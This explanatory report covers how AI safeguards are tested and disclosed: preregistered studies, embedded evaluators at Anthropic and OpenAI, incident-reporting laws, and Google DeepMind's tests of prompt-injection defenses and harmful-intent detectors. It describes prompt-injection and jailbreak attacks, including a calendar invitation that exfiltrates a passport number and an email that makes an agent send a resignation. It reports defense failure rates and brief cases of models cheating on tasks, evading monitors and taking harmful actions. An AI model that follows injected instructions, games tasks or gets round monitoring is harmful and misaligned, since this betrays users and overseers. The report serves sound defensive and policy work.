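Journals could offer registered reports without building anything new, but AI journals have been slow to do so. Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist in Norway, checked the 20 leading AI journals a few years ago. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none accepted registered reports. In a column for an AI research association's magazine, Gundersen found none of the usual objections convincing, though he granted that the format suits only experiments that test a definite hypothesis. He thought it didn't suit new ideas that researchers are racing to publish.

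Conferences are a bigger obstacle, because they publish much of the important work in AI and most review each paper once, against a single deadline. Gundersen notes that a conference with several review rounds a year could accept the plan in one round and the results in a later one. If the authors didn't finish in time, the conference would have to publish a plan with no results or nothing at all. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that AI venues should require preregistration, and reported in 2025 that none did.

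### What happened when researchers tried it

NeurIPS hosted the two preregistration workshops mentioned earlier. The first, proposed in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, produced 23 papers, at least two on adversarial robustness.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum*, Yuezhang, Li and Chen (2020) simulated the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. They predicted that three features of its structure would help a neural network resist adversarial examples. Their plan specified two standard attacks, the largest change each could make to a picture, and several checks that the attacks were working. They could still adjust the attacks' settings, so that a badly tuned attack wouldn't make the network look robust.

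The prediction failed. Under the larger of the two limits on how much an attack could change a picture, the stronger attack cut accuracy on handwritten digits to 4.9% for the simulated cerebellum and to zero for an ordinary network. Yuezhang and colleagues published this as a negative result and listed their departures from the plan. They had processed pictures in larger batches, tried wider networks, and skipped one of the checks on the attacks because they saw no great improvement to explain.

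They also ran the experiment with one picture at a time, which was not in the plan. The same kind of network now got 48% of the attacked pictures right, and 95% with the smaller limit. Without a plan on file, they could easily have made this the main finding. Instead they reported it in an appendix as unexpected. They suspected that the attack was poorly tuned for this setting, but didn't have the computing power to check.

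A more recent example concerns language models, which companies often surround with several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this idea in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, using seven safeguards, 100 harmful requests and adaptive attacks, mainly on Vicuna-7B, an old open model. They fixed their hypotheses and main comparisons before the first run.

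The main result was negative, as Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't tell which safeguards, if any, worked well together. If two safeguards have different weaknesses, different requests should get past them, but for every pair, the overlap was too close to what they saw when they attacked the unprotected model twice. Testing safeguards separately also made them look too effective. From the separate tests, Alotaibi and Ahmed expected attacks to succeed on 47% of requests against six of the safeguards combined, but the actual figure was 57%. Adding the seventh, a filter that classifies requests and answers, reduced this to 2%, but the protected model then refused 83% of harmless requests.

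Alotaibi and Ahmed disclosed two departures from their plan. They added a pair of safeguards after one of the planned pairs proved impossible to measure, and they made a broader claim about refusals than they had registered. When they repeated the experiment on a second model, the first two runs seemed to confirm their main result, but a third made the measurement too unstable to support any conclusion. Researchers free to stop after two runs might have published the apparent confirmation.

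A preregistered measure of success can still be a poor one. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about British building rules from a collection of official documents. The attacker adds false documents so that the system gives, say, the wrong width for an escape stair. Yingyan He registered ten hypotheses, each with a test and threshold, before running the first attack. Without a defense, false passages of text led the system to give the attacker's answer to 33 of 150 questions.

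The full three-part defense met the registered criterion, and six of the seven combinations of its parts met the threshold. But an attack counted as successful only if the system gave the attacker's answer, so the defense could also pass by refusing to answer. Every combination that included the third part, which checks answers against their sources, refused 69% to 80% of the questions under attack. These combinations also lowered accuracy by up to 74 percentage points when there was no attack. The thesis reports these results and concludes that researchers should always publish the refusal rate next to the attack success rate. A reader who saw only that the defense had passed a preregistered test would not have known that it refused most questions under attack.

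Several other groups preregistered related work in 2026 and reported failed predictions. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests ways to stop models from earning high scores by cheating on a task. The researchers expected cheating to stay below 10% in one run, but it reached 40.5%. In another run, their method cut cheating to 2.19%, and they reported that this missed their 2% threshold. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports that both predictions registered for one experiment were wrong. *TARE* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of backdoor defenses, lists six decisions that the researchers made after they had data.

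These examples are encouraging, but people who preregister voluntarily are probably more candid than average. Some also kept the plan in their own code repository, where dates are easier to alter than on a public register. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has said it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations without losing quality, but few details are available. No major AI company seems to have published a preregistered test of its own safeguards.

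### Planning an attack that has to adapt

Nobody can fully describe an adaptive attack in advance, because the attackers decide what to try next based on what has just failed. If they had to list every attempt beforehand, the test would be static. But researchers can specify almost everything else about the test in advance. The table gives an invented plan for testing a filter meant to protect an email agent from prompt injection.

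| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Defense | One version of the filter and the agent, with no changes during the test |
| Access | Attackers know how the filter works and learn whether it blocked an email, but don't see its confidence score |
| Budget | Four people for five days, plus 2,000 automated attempts on each of 100 tasks |
| Stopping rule | Work on each task until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out |
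| Measure of success | Share of the 100 tasks in which any attempt makes the agent do what the attacker wants, with successes checked by hand |
| Comparison | The same budget against the agent without the filter |
| Usefulness | Ordinary tasks completed with and without the filter |
| Threshold | Attacks succeed on at most 10 tasks, and the agent completes at least 95% as many ordinary tasks as before |
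| Publication | All these figures within three months, whatever they are |

The stopping rule may matter most. People testing their own defense are tempted to stop attacking as soon as the defense looks good, and a fixed budget requires them to continue. A fixed budget also helps readers interpret a failed attack. None of Alotaibi and Ahmed's 300 attempts on their second model got past all seven safeguards. They reported finding no successful attack within their search budget, and did not claim that the true success rate was zero.

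The plan can also let researchers change the study partway through, which Vaccaro's form allows if they state the trigger in advance. Here, they might specify that if attacks succeed on fewer than half the tasks without the filter, the attackers get another week to improve their methods before they try the filter. This would keep the filter from looking effective only because the attacks were weak.

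If the developers repair the filter during the test, they should report the result for the original version and register a new test for the repaired one. Otherwise they could keep repairing the filter until the attackers happened to fail, and report only that result. The promise to publish covers the results but need not cover working attacks.

Preregistration can't make attackers more skilled, and authors could register a budget so small that almost any defense would survive it. With a registered report, reviewers would at least see such weaknesses in time to object. Sabre's developers, whose image defense had impossible results, had taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks. A reviewer who read that in a plan could have asked for a better attack before the experiment, when the authors had much less to lose by agreeing.

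### Is it worth the trouble?

Vaccaro quotes a group of economists who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They think preregistration suits expensive studies with human volunteers, because few people can afford to run those many times and choose the best result. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes this kind of selection a bigger problem, because a researcher can make hundreds of one-dollar tries without anyone else knowing.

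If an experiment is quick to run, anyone who doubts the result can run the code again, but this only confirms that the published configuration gives the published result. It doesn't reveal the configurations that the authors tried and left out. An outsider could look for those, or attack the defense directly, but good adaptive attacks often take a lot of effort.

Researchers can also cheat by running the study first and registering it afterward. Vaccaro's form requires them to state that they have not begun collecting data. A false statement would be more serious than a convenient omission, but it would still be hard to catch.

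Preregistration allows exploration, although people also commonly worry that it discourages it. Exploration has led to many important discoveries about AI, and researchers can still report anything they stumble on, as Yuezhang and colleagues did, as long as they don't present it as something they predicted. There is also some evidence that registered reports are no less original than other papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and saw no difference in novelty or creativity.

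Delay is a more serious drawback. Psychologists who have preregistered studies say that preregistration improves their work but makes projects slightly longer and more stressful. Waiting for reviewers to approve a plan adds more time, and in AI, a company may have replaced the model by the time the review is finished. Researchers could avoid most of this delay by developing a defense however they like and preregistering only the final test, once they have a version they want other people to rely on. Filling in a plan like the one above would take perhaps a day, compared with a week for the attacks that follow.

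## Can outside evaluators and disclosure laws bring failures to light?

Preregistration reveals little about a company that never files a plan, but outsiders may learn more if they can see the company's tests or if the law requires the company to report them. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices, and evaluators have already reported weak defenses at both companies. But the companies can remove evidence from the evaluators' reports, and the main disclosure laws mostly require companies to report harm, not safeguards that failed in testing.

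### Evaluators inside Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and reviews companies' assessments of their own risks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it can't make all its safety information public because some of it could help malicious people or competitors, so it would let evaluators study the information and publish their conclusions.

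The six-person METR team has company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged communications and, in most cases, details of how its models are built. Anthropic argues that evaluators also work with other companies and rarely need those details to judge risk.

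Other evaluators get less access. For a narrow study, Anthropic may decide what the evaluators see and require its approval before they publish. METR's team and evaluators with broader access can publish without approval. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's findings. But it can make METR remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on what belongs in those categories. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction and describe the access it received.

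### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI had supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, but those tests mostly measured what a model could do. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same employee-level access that Anthropic had pledged. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

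Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which the nonprofit research lab will work as an outside evaluator. For six weeks from early December, its staff will study how well OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models and read the reasoning these models write before answering. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

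Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to redact any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction could hide a lot, since a company may first discover a failure in a model it hasn't released. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, so at least some people outside the company's management will see them.

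Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable." Apollo also can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring program missed most of the attacks in an internal test, for example, Apollo would have to find the records or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to describe such limits an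 essential part of the agreement.

METR will look for misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role is more like contract work than an independent assessment.

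| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, tests and records |
| Who controls the report | METR | Transluce, but it can't report on internal-only models |
| What the company can redact | Categories agreed in advance, as Anthropic interprets them | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator disclose that redactions mattered? | Yes | Yes |
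| Payment | None for METR's autumn assessment, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |

OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Transluce says its terms give OpenAI an advance copy of the report, but doesn't mention how long OpenAI can delay publication.

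Many safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz shares the criticism but welcomes the program, because nobody forced OpenAI to invite anyone and the four organizations are credible. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, so the pilot could still lead to something closer to the original promise.

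### What the first reports revealed

On November 5, METR published a report based on its closer access to Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It doesn't test any safeguard, but it is the best example so far of how redactions work in practice.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

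METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't use it to narrow the wide range around METR's estimate.

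METR also describes Anthropic's right as covering any non-public information, which is broader than the agreed categories in the October announcement. This may be because the work began in August, before the announcement. If that isn't the reason, METR's right to publish is weaker in practice than the announcement suggested.

An earlier METR review revealed more about a defense, although the reviewers had less access. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers agreed in October, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or training. Unpublished examples of past misbehavior, and of how Anthropic's monitoring responded, convinced them that the monitoring was weaker than they would have expected from the public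 version of the report.

The reviewers also criticized a benchmark that Anthropic had used to estimate whether a model could evade the company's monitoring. The benchmark left out some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. According to 春夏冬, such tactics later appeared in real incidents.

Anthropic had the right to block that review or cut any part of it, and did neither. METR says its exchanges with the company before publication changed none of its conclusions. This is encouraging, but published reviews are a biased sample, since readers might never hear of one that a company blocked.

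METR has also attacked companies' monitoring. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October it reported a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. METR says each test found several new vulnerabilities. These reports are the clearest evidence that outsiders can publicize failures inside AI companies, and both came out before the companies announced their new programs.

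Companies do not always redact so much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. Perhaps companies are more protective of information about the pace of their research, because competitors could use it. If so, evaluators may find it easier to report a failed monitor than a research advantage.

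### Conclusions without evidence

When a company redacts the evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that such trust is a poor basis for safety standards because the science is too young. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what the rules should be. Other researchers can improve on those decisions only if they see the evidence.

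Anthropic would reply that full publication isn't possible, and that a well-informed outsider's conclusion is better than nothing. Both points can be right. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outsiders can't repeat a test that depends on a company's private records.

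Secrecy and openness conflict less over failed defenses than they seem to. Contracts could bar a company from ever redacting a few facts: which defense the evaluators tested, what the attackers knew, how many attempts they made, how many succeeded, and whether the company has since fixed the problem. These facts would rarely help an attacker much, and they would let readers distinguish a defense that failed once in 10,000 attempts from one that failed every time.

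### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. But it pays the consulting firm Accenture to assess it, though it said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). No such fund exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, so Accenture has a lot to lose if the relationship goes badly.

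METR is better protected. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, and in August 2026 it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it still needs companies to give it access, and they also let it use their models for free. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back. METR's October review suggests that this risk hasn't stopped it from being critical, though readers can't tell from a published report what its writers decided to leave out.

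Government testers depend less on a company's goodwill and can know things that private evaluators don't. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the American and British institutes with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence and threat modeling. But governments may have their own reasons for secrecy, as the dispute over Fable 5 suggested.

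Companies also disclose some failures themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes two incidents partly to "a failure of operational security" and partly to the willingness of the company's models to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR as well as its own analysis. Such outside reviews may be easiest to arrange when they are least needed, because a company that has already admitted a failure has less to lose from one.

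### What the laws make companies report

A law can cover companies that would never invite an evaluator. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

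- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

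Only the last of these can apply when nobody has been hurt, and it excludes the tests most likely to reveal the problem. The universal jailbreak that British testers found for GPT-5.5 apparently would not have qualified, because the testers caused no harm and the model did not deceive OpenAI.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage such risks. A company that knew a safeguard had failed could therefore violate the law by claiming that it worked, but it may not have to disclose the failure. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only an anonymized annual summary of them, starting in 2027.

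New York came closer to requiring companies to disclose failed safeguards. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls if the failure provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even when nobody had been harmed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amendments brought its definition of an incident close to California's. From January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state.

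The case for the narrower definition is that testers break safeguards all the time, and if every success counted as an incident, officials would get thousands of reports of little importance. Companies might also test less to have less to report. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by setting a threshold for reporting, such as a universal jailbreak that gives useful help with weapons and still works after 30 days.

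Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which will require large developers to have annual independent audits starting in 2028. An auditor might find a failed test that the company never mentioned and that an incident report wouldn't cover. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors examine and how much they can publish.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives officials more information about tests. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its incident rules also concern mainly harm. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten to report a death, and 15 to report other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They report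 to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

Separately, the companies that sign the code's safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, with evaluation results and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to update the report if they have reason to think the argument no longer holds. A company that followed these rules honestly would probably have to tell the AI Office about a serious failure even if nobody had been harmed. But the public gets at most a summary, so researchers deciding which defenses to build on may not learn of the failure.

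### Protecting testers without an invitation

Companies choose their embedded evaluators, but outsiders find many flaws on their own initiative. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for these outsiders. Companies would offer a legal safe harbor to anyone who tests in good faith and follows reasonable disclosure rules, and would promise not to close their accounts. To help companies tell testers from attackers, they suggest that universities or other trusted organizations could vouch for researchers. They also want a fair appeals process for people who lose their accounts.

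Someone who breaks one chatbot may not know that the same method works on others, or whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programs that accept reports about more than conventional security bugs, and a shared center that would pass each report to every affected developer. Software security has long had similar arrangements.

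A shared center could also help count failures. If every report used the same form, people could compare how many flaws testers found in different products and how long the repairs took. The counts would need careful interpretation, because a popular product with a generous bounty will attract more reports than an obscure one with no bounty.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. Anthropic's HackerOne program and OpenAI's biology bounty both accept reports of jailbreaks, though OpenAI's confidentiality rule means that its bounty adds little to the public record. The shared center has made less progress. CNAS has proposed giving part of this job to US government bodies, which suggests that the industry has no working system.

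### Comparing models from the outside

In its July 2026 AI Security Leaderboard, FAR.AI compared what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models. It attacked all four under the same conditions and named each model in the published results.

When outside evaluators test a company's public product, the company can't redact the results or keep a bad one private by declining to take part. Companies that write their own safety reports can each choose an attack that their safeguards resist. If an outside evaluator runs the same attacks on every product, buyers can see which is weakest, which puts pressure on the companies that do worst.

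Outside testers can't examine a company's internal monitoring or unreleased models, so they would have missed the weaknesses METR found. The company can also close their accounts, so the proposed safe harbor would help organizations like FAR.AI as well as individual researchers.

Publishing the results might point attackers to the easiest target, but they can already try several models, and knowing the price of breaking a model tells them little if they don't have the method. Customers and regulators have fewer ways to find out which models are easiest to break.

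A more serious problem is that developers can prepare for the test. Suppose one company trains its filter on the kinds of attack FAR.AI uses, so that the filter stops 99% of them but only 60% of unfamiliar ones. A rival's filter stops 90% of both. The first company would rank higher on the leaderboard even though its filter lets through four times as many unfamiliar attacks.

FAR.AI could make preparation harder by changing its attacks in every round, keeping some of them secret and inviting other teams to compete. Results from different rounds would then be harder to compare, because a lower price might reflect a weaker model or better attackers. Running each new set of attacks on an older model as well would help distinguish between these explanations, if the company kept that model available.

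## Have published failures changed what AI developers do?

In four cases from 2025 and 2026, leading AI developers changed what they were doing after bad test results. But they had run most of the tests themselves, and in at least two cases they acted before the public knew about the results. It is much harder to find a developer that changed what it was doing because of a failure someone else published.

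### Google tests its own defenses

Google DeepMind has been attacking successive versions of its Gemini model since early 2024 to see how easily prompt injections mislead it. In May 2025, Shi, Lin and colleagues reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that most of the eight defenses they evaluated had done badly.

In the main test, a user mentioned a passport number to Gemini 2.0 and then asked it to summarize a calendar invitation. An attacker had written the invitation to get the model to copy the number to a place where the attacker could read it. The attacker didn't know the number in advance, and the same invitation text had to work across hundreds of invented conversations.

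Shi and colleagues used three automated methods to write these texts. They first tuned the attacks against Gemini with no defense and tried them on each defended version, which is a static evaluation. Then they tuned the attacks against each defense. The table shows the best of the three methods in each case. With no defense, the best attack always succeeded.

| Defense | What it does | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
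|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | Describes prompt injection to the model, with examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Reminds the model, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text with very improbable wording | 99.8% | 75.0% |
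| Self-reflection | Asks the model to check for an attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Has another model check whether the response follows instructions in the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Has another model check whether the response fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

For two of the defenses, the adaptive attack succeeded much less often than the static one. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defenses gave the automated search misleading feedback, as some image defenses had done by hiding their gradients. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the fairer measure. By that measure, six of the eight defenses failed at least 66% of the time.

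The warning and the user instruction classifier worked much better, but Shi and colleagues think both are probably too well suited to this simple test because the attacker needed the model to take only one extra action. The warning could also interfere when a user wants the agent to give an airline a passport number.

Google DeepMind then tried adversarial training. The team generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with safe responses and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. In the first test, which used 1,799 prompts with attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5.

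When the team tuned its attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar test. In a similar test with email, the best attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. The training almost completely stopped attacks that rely on strings of random characters, but it was less effective against attacks in ordinary language. Success rates fell by about 47 percentage points on average across the three methods and two tests. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have "incorrectly concluded" that the model was more robust than it was.

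Shi and colleagues also combined the training with the warning, which reduced the success rate of the strongest attack in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the warning alone, the same method succeeded 10.8% of the time on the older model. So most of the protection in this test came from a reminder in the prompt, which is one of the easiest defenses to add. The researchers don't say whether they tuned the attack again for the combination, and if they didn't, 6.2% may be too low.

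Because of these results, Google DeepMind now continuously runs the adaptive attacks against past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini, and uses the successful ones as training data. But the version of Gemini 2.5 in the report dates from April 2025, a month before the report came out, so the company had acted on its findings before publishing them. The report was mainly useful to other developers, who could see how misleading a drop from 92% to 18% can be.

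### Why companies keep prompt-level defenses

Prompt-level defenses, such as Spotlighting and the warning, change only the text that a model receives. In October 2025, Nasr's group got past Spotlighting and two similar defenses at least 95% of the time. If published failures change what developers do, prompt-level defenses should have become less popular.

Published failures don't seem to have changed what AI developers do. Microsoft developed Spotlighting and lets customers turn it on in their own products. In an undated guide, the company tells developers to run it on documents, emails and web pages before passing them to the model. In December 2025 OpenAI listed safety instructions in the model's context among its browser agent's defenses. Google's defenses still included a prompt-level layer in April 2026, according to a summary on daily.dev.

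The companies explain that each of these defenses is only one layer among several. Elsewhere, Microsoft advises developers to assume that prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that can contain it. Google argues that layers force attackers to use methods that are easier to spot or require more resources.

The companies were already giving this explanation before the October tests. Microsoft (2025) described the same approach in July, combining Spotlighting and carefully written system prompts with detectors and fixed rules that block known ways of stealing data. Google published its own list of layers in June. Companies have also kept adding filters. In July 2026 Microsoft began previewing one that quarantines emails containing prompt injections before an AI assistant can read them, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections*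 (2026).

### A problem that may never go away

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and a leading AI developer both warned that prompt injection may be permanent. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, compares it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* with SQL injection, an older problem that engineers did solve.

In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation. They take in one stream of text and predict what comes next, whether the text came from the user or from a stranger's email. David C therefore thinks prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way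 SQL injection can be.

He recommends using ordinary software rules, which don't depend on the model's judgment, to limit what the system can do. In a simple version, a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading email from strangers would then lose access to sensitive tools while it did so. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

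Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) said prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. OpenAI had trained a model to attack Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. In one example, the attacking model wrote an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI responded to a new class of such attacks by retraining the agent and strengthening the safeguards around it. The post gives no attack success rates before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much the update helped.

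OpenAI also limits what the agent can do. Atlas asks for confirmation before some important actions, such as buying something or sending an email, and users can run the agent without giving it access to their accounts. Gavish (2026) similarly wrote in April, in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google's defenses include fixed rules about which links and combinations of tools Gemini can use.

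The link in David C's post to the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues is the clearest sign that a published failure influenced official advice, although his main argument is about how language models work and does not depend on the study. OpenAI's post is about attacks the company found itself.

### When a weak layer helps

Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that no security fix is perfect, so a defense that works 99% of the time is still worth having. He points out that the fix for SQL injection works every time when programmers apply it correctly, and that databases would be unsafe if it worked only 99% of the time.

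He is right that stopping 99% of attacks isn't enough to make a dangerous system safe. An imperfect defense can still be useful where a successful attack does little damage. Suppose a company's email agent can only draft replies for a person to approve. It receives 1,000 malicious emails a year, and each successful attack wastes $10 of someone's time. If every attack succeeds, the company loses $10,000. A filter that stops 90% of them reduces the loss to $1,000.

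Now suppose the company trusts the filter enough to let the agent make payments, and each successful attack costs $500. The filter still lets 100 attacks through, so the company loses $50,000, five times what it lost with no filter and a restricted agent. False confidence in the filter has left the company worse off, much as a weak version of Glaze could harm artists who post more work because they trust it.

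A weak layer can also help defenders detect an attack. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so their early failures may show up in the logs. This only works if someone monitors the logs and can respond. If a filter discards suspicious emails without alerting anyone, an attacker can keep trying indefinitely.

A layer of defense should make attacks take more work, and developers can measure whether it does. One of Shi and colleagues' attack methods reached an 82% success rate against Spotlighting after 1,080 queries to the model. With no defense, the same method reached 100% after 4,320 queries. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the success rates differ, but they give no sign that Spotlighting made the attacker work harder. David C still lists it among the techniques that can make injection more difficult. That may be true when attackers send everyone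 the same text, since two of the three static attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against Spotlighting.

### Google DeepMind cuts back on a research tool

The next case is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a tool that safety researchers had hoped to build defenses on. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept people can understand. With a good enough dictionary, they might be able to see whether a model is deceiving its users.

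Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, once named making SAEs for larger models as one of its two main goals. By March 2025, the team wanted to know whether SAEs had any practical use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised their requests with jailbreaks.

Smith and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with linear probes, a much simpler method. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, using weights learned from labeled examples. They trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, which included types of jailbreak absent from the training data.

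The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts and the SAE-based detector to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a detector that used only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. But the linear probe was nearly perfect on both. It scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't sort the training examples properly. One using about 20 features could, but it still did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

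The SAEs did help in one way, by leading the researchers to a flaw in their data. One of the best features for telling the two sets of prompts apart seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this and similar problems before the main comparison. The correction also helped the linear probe, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

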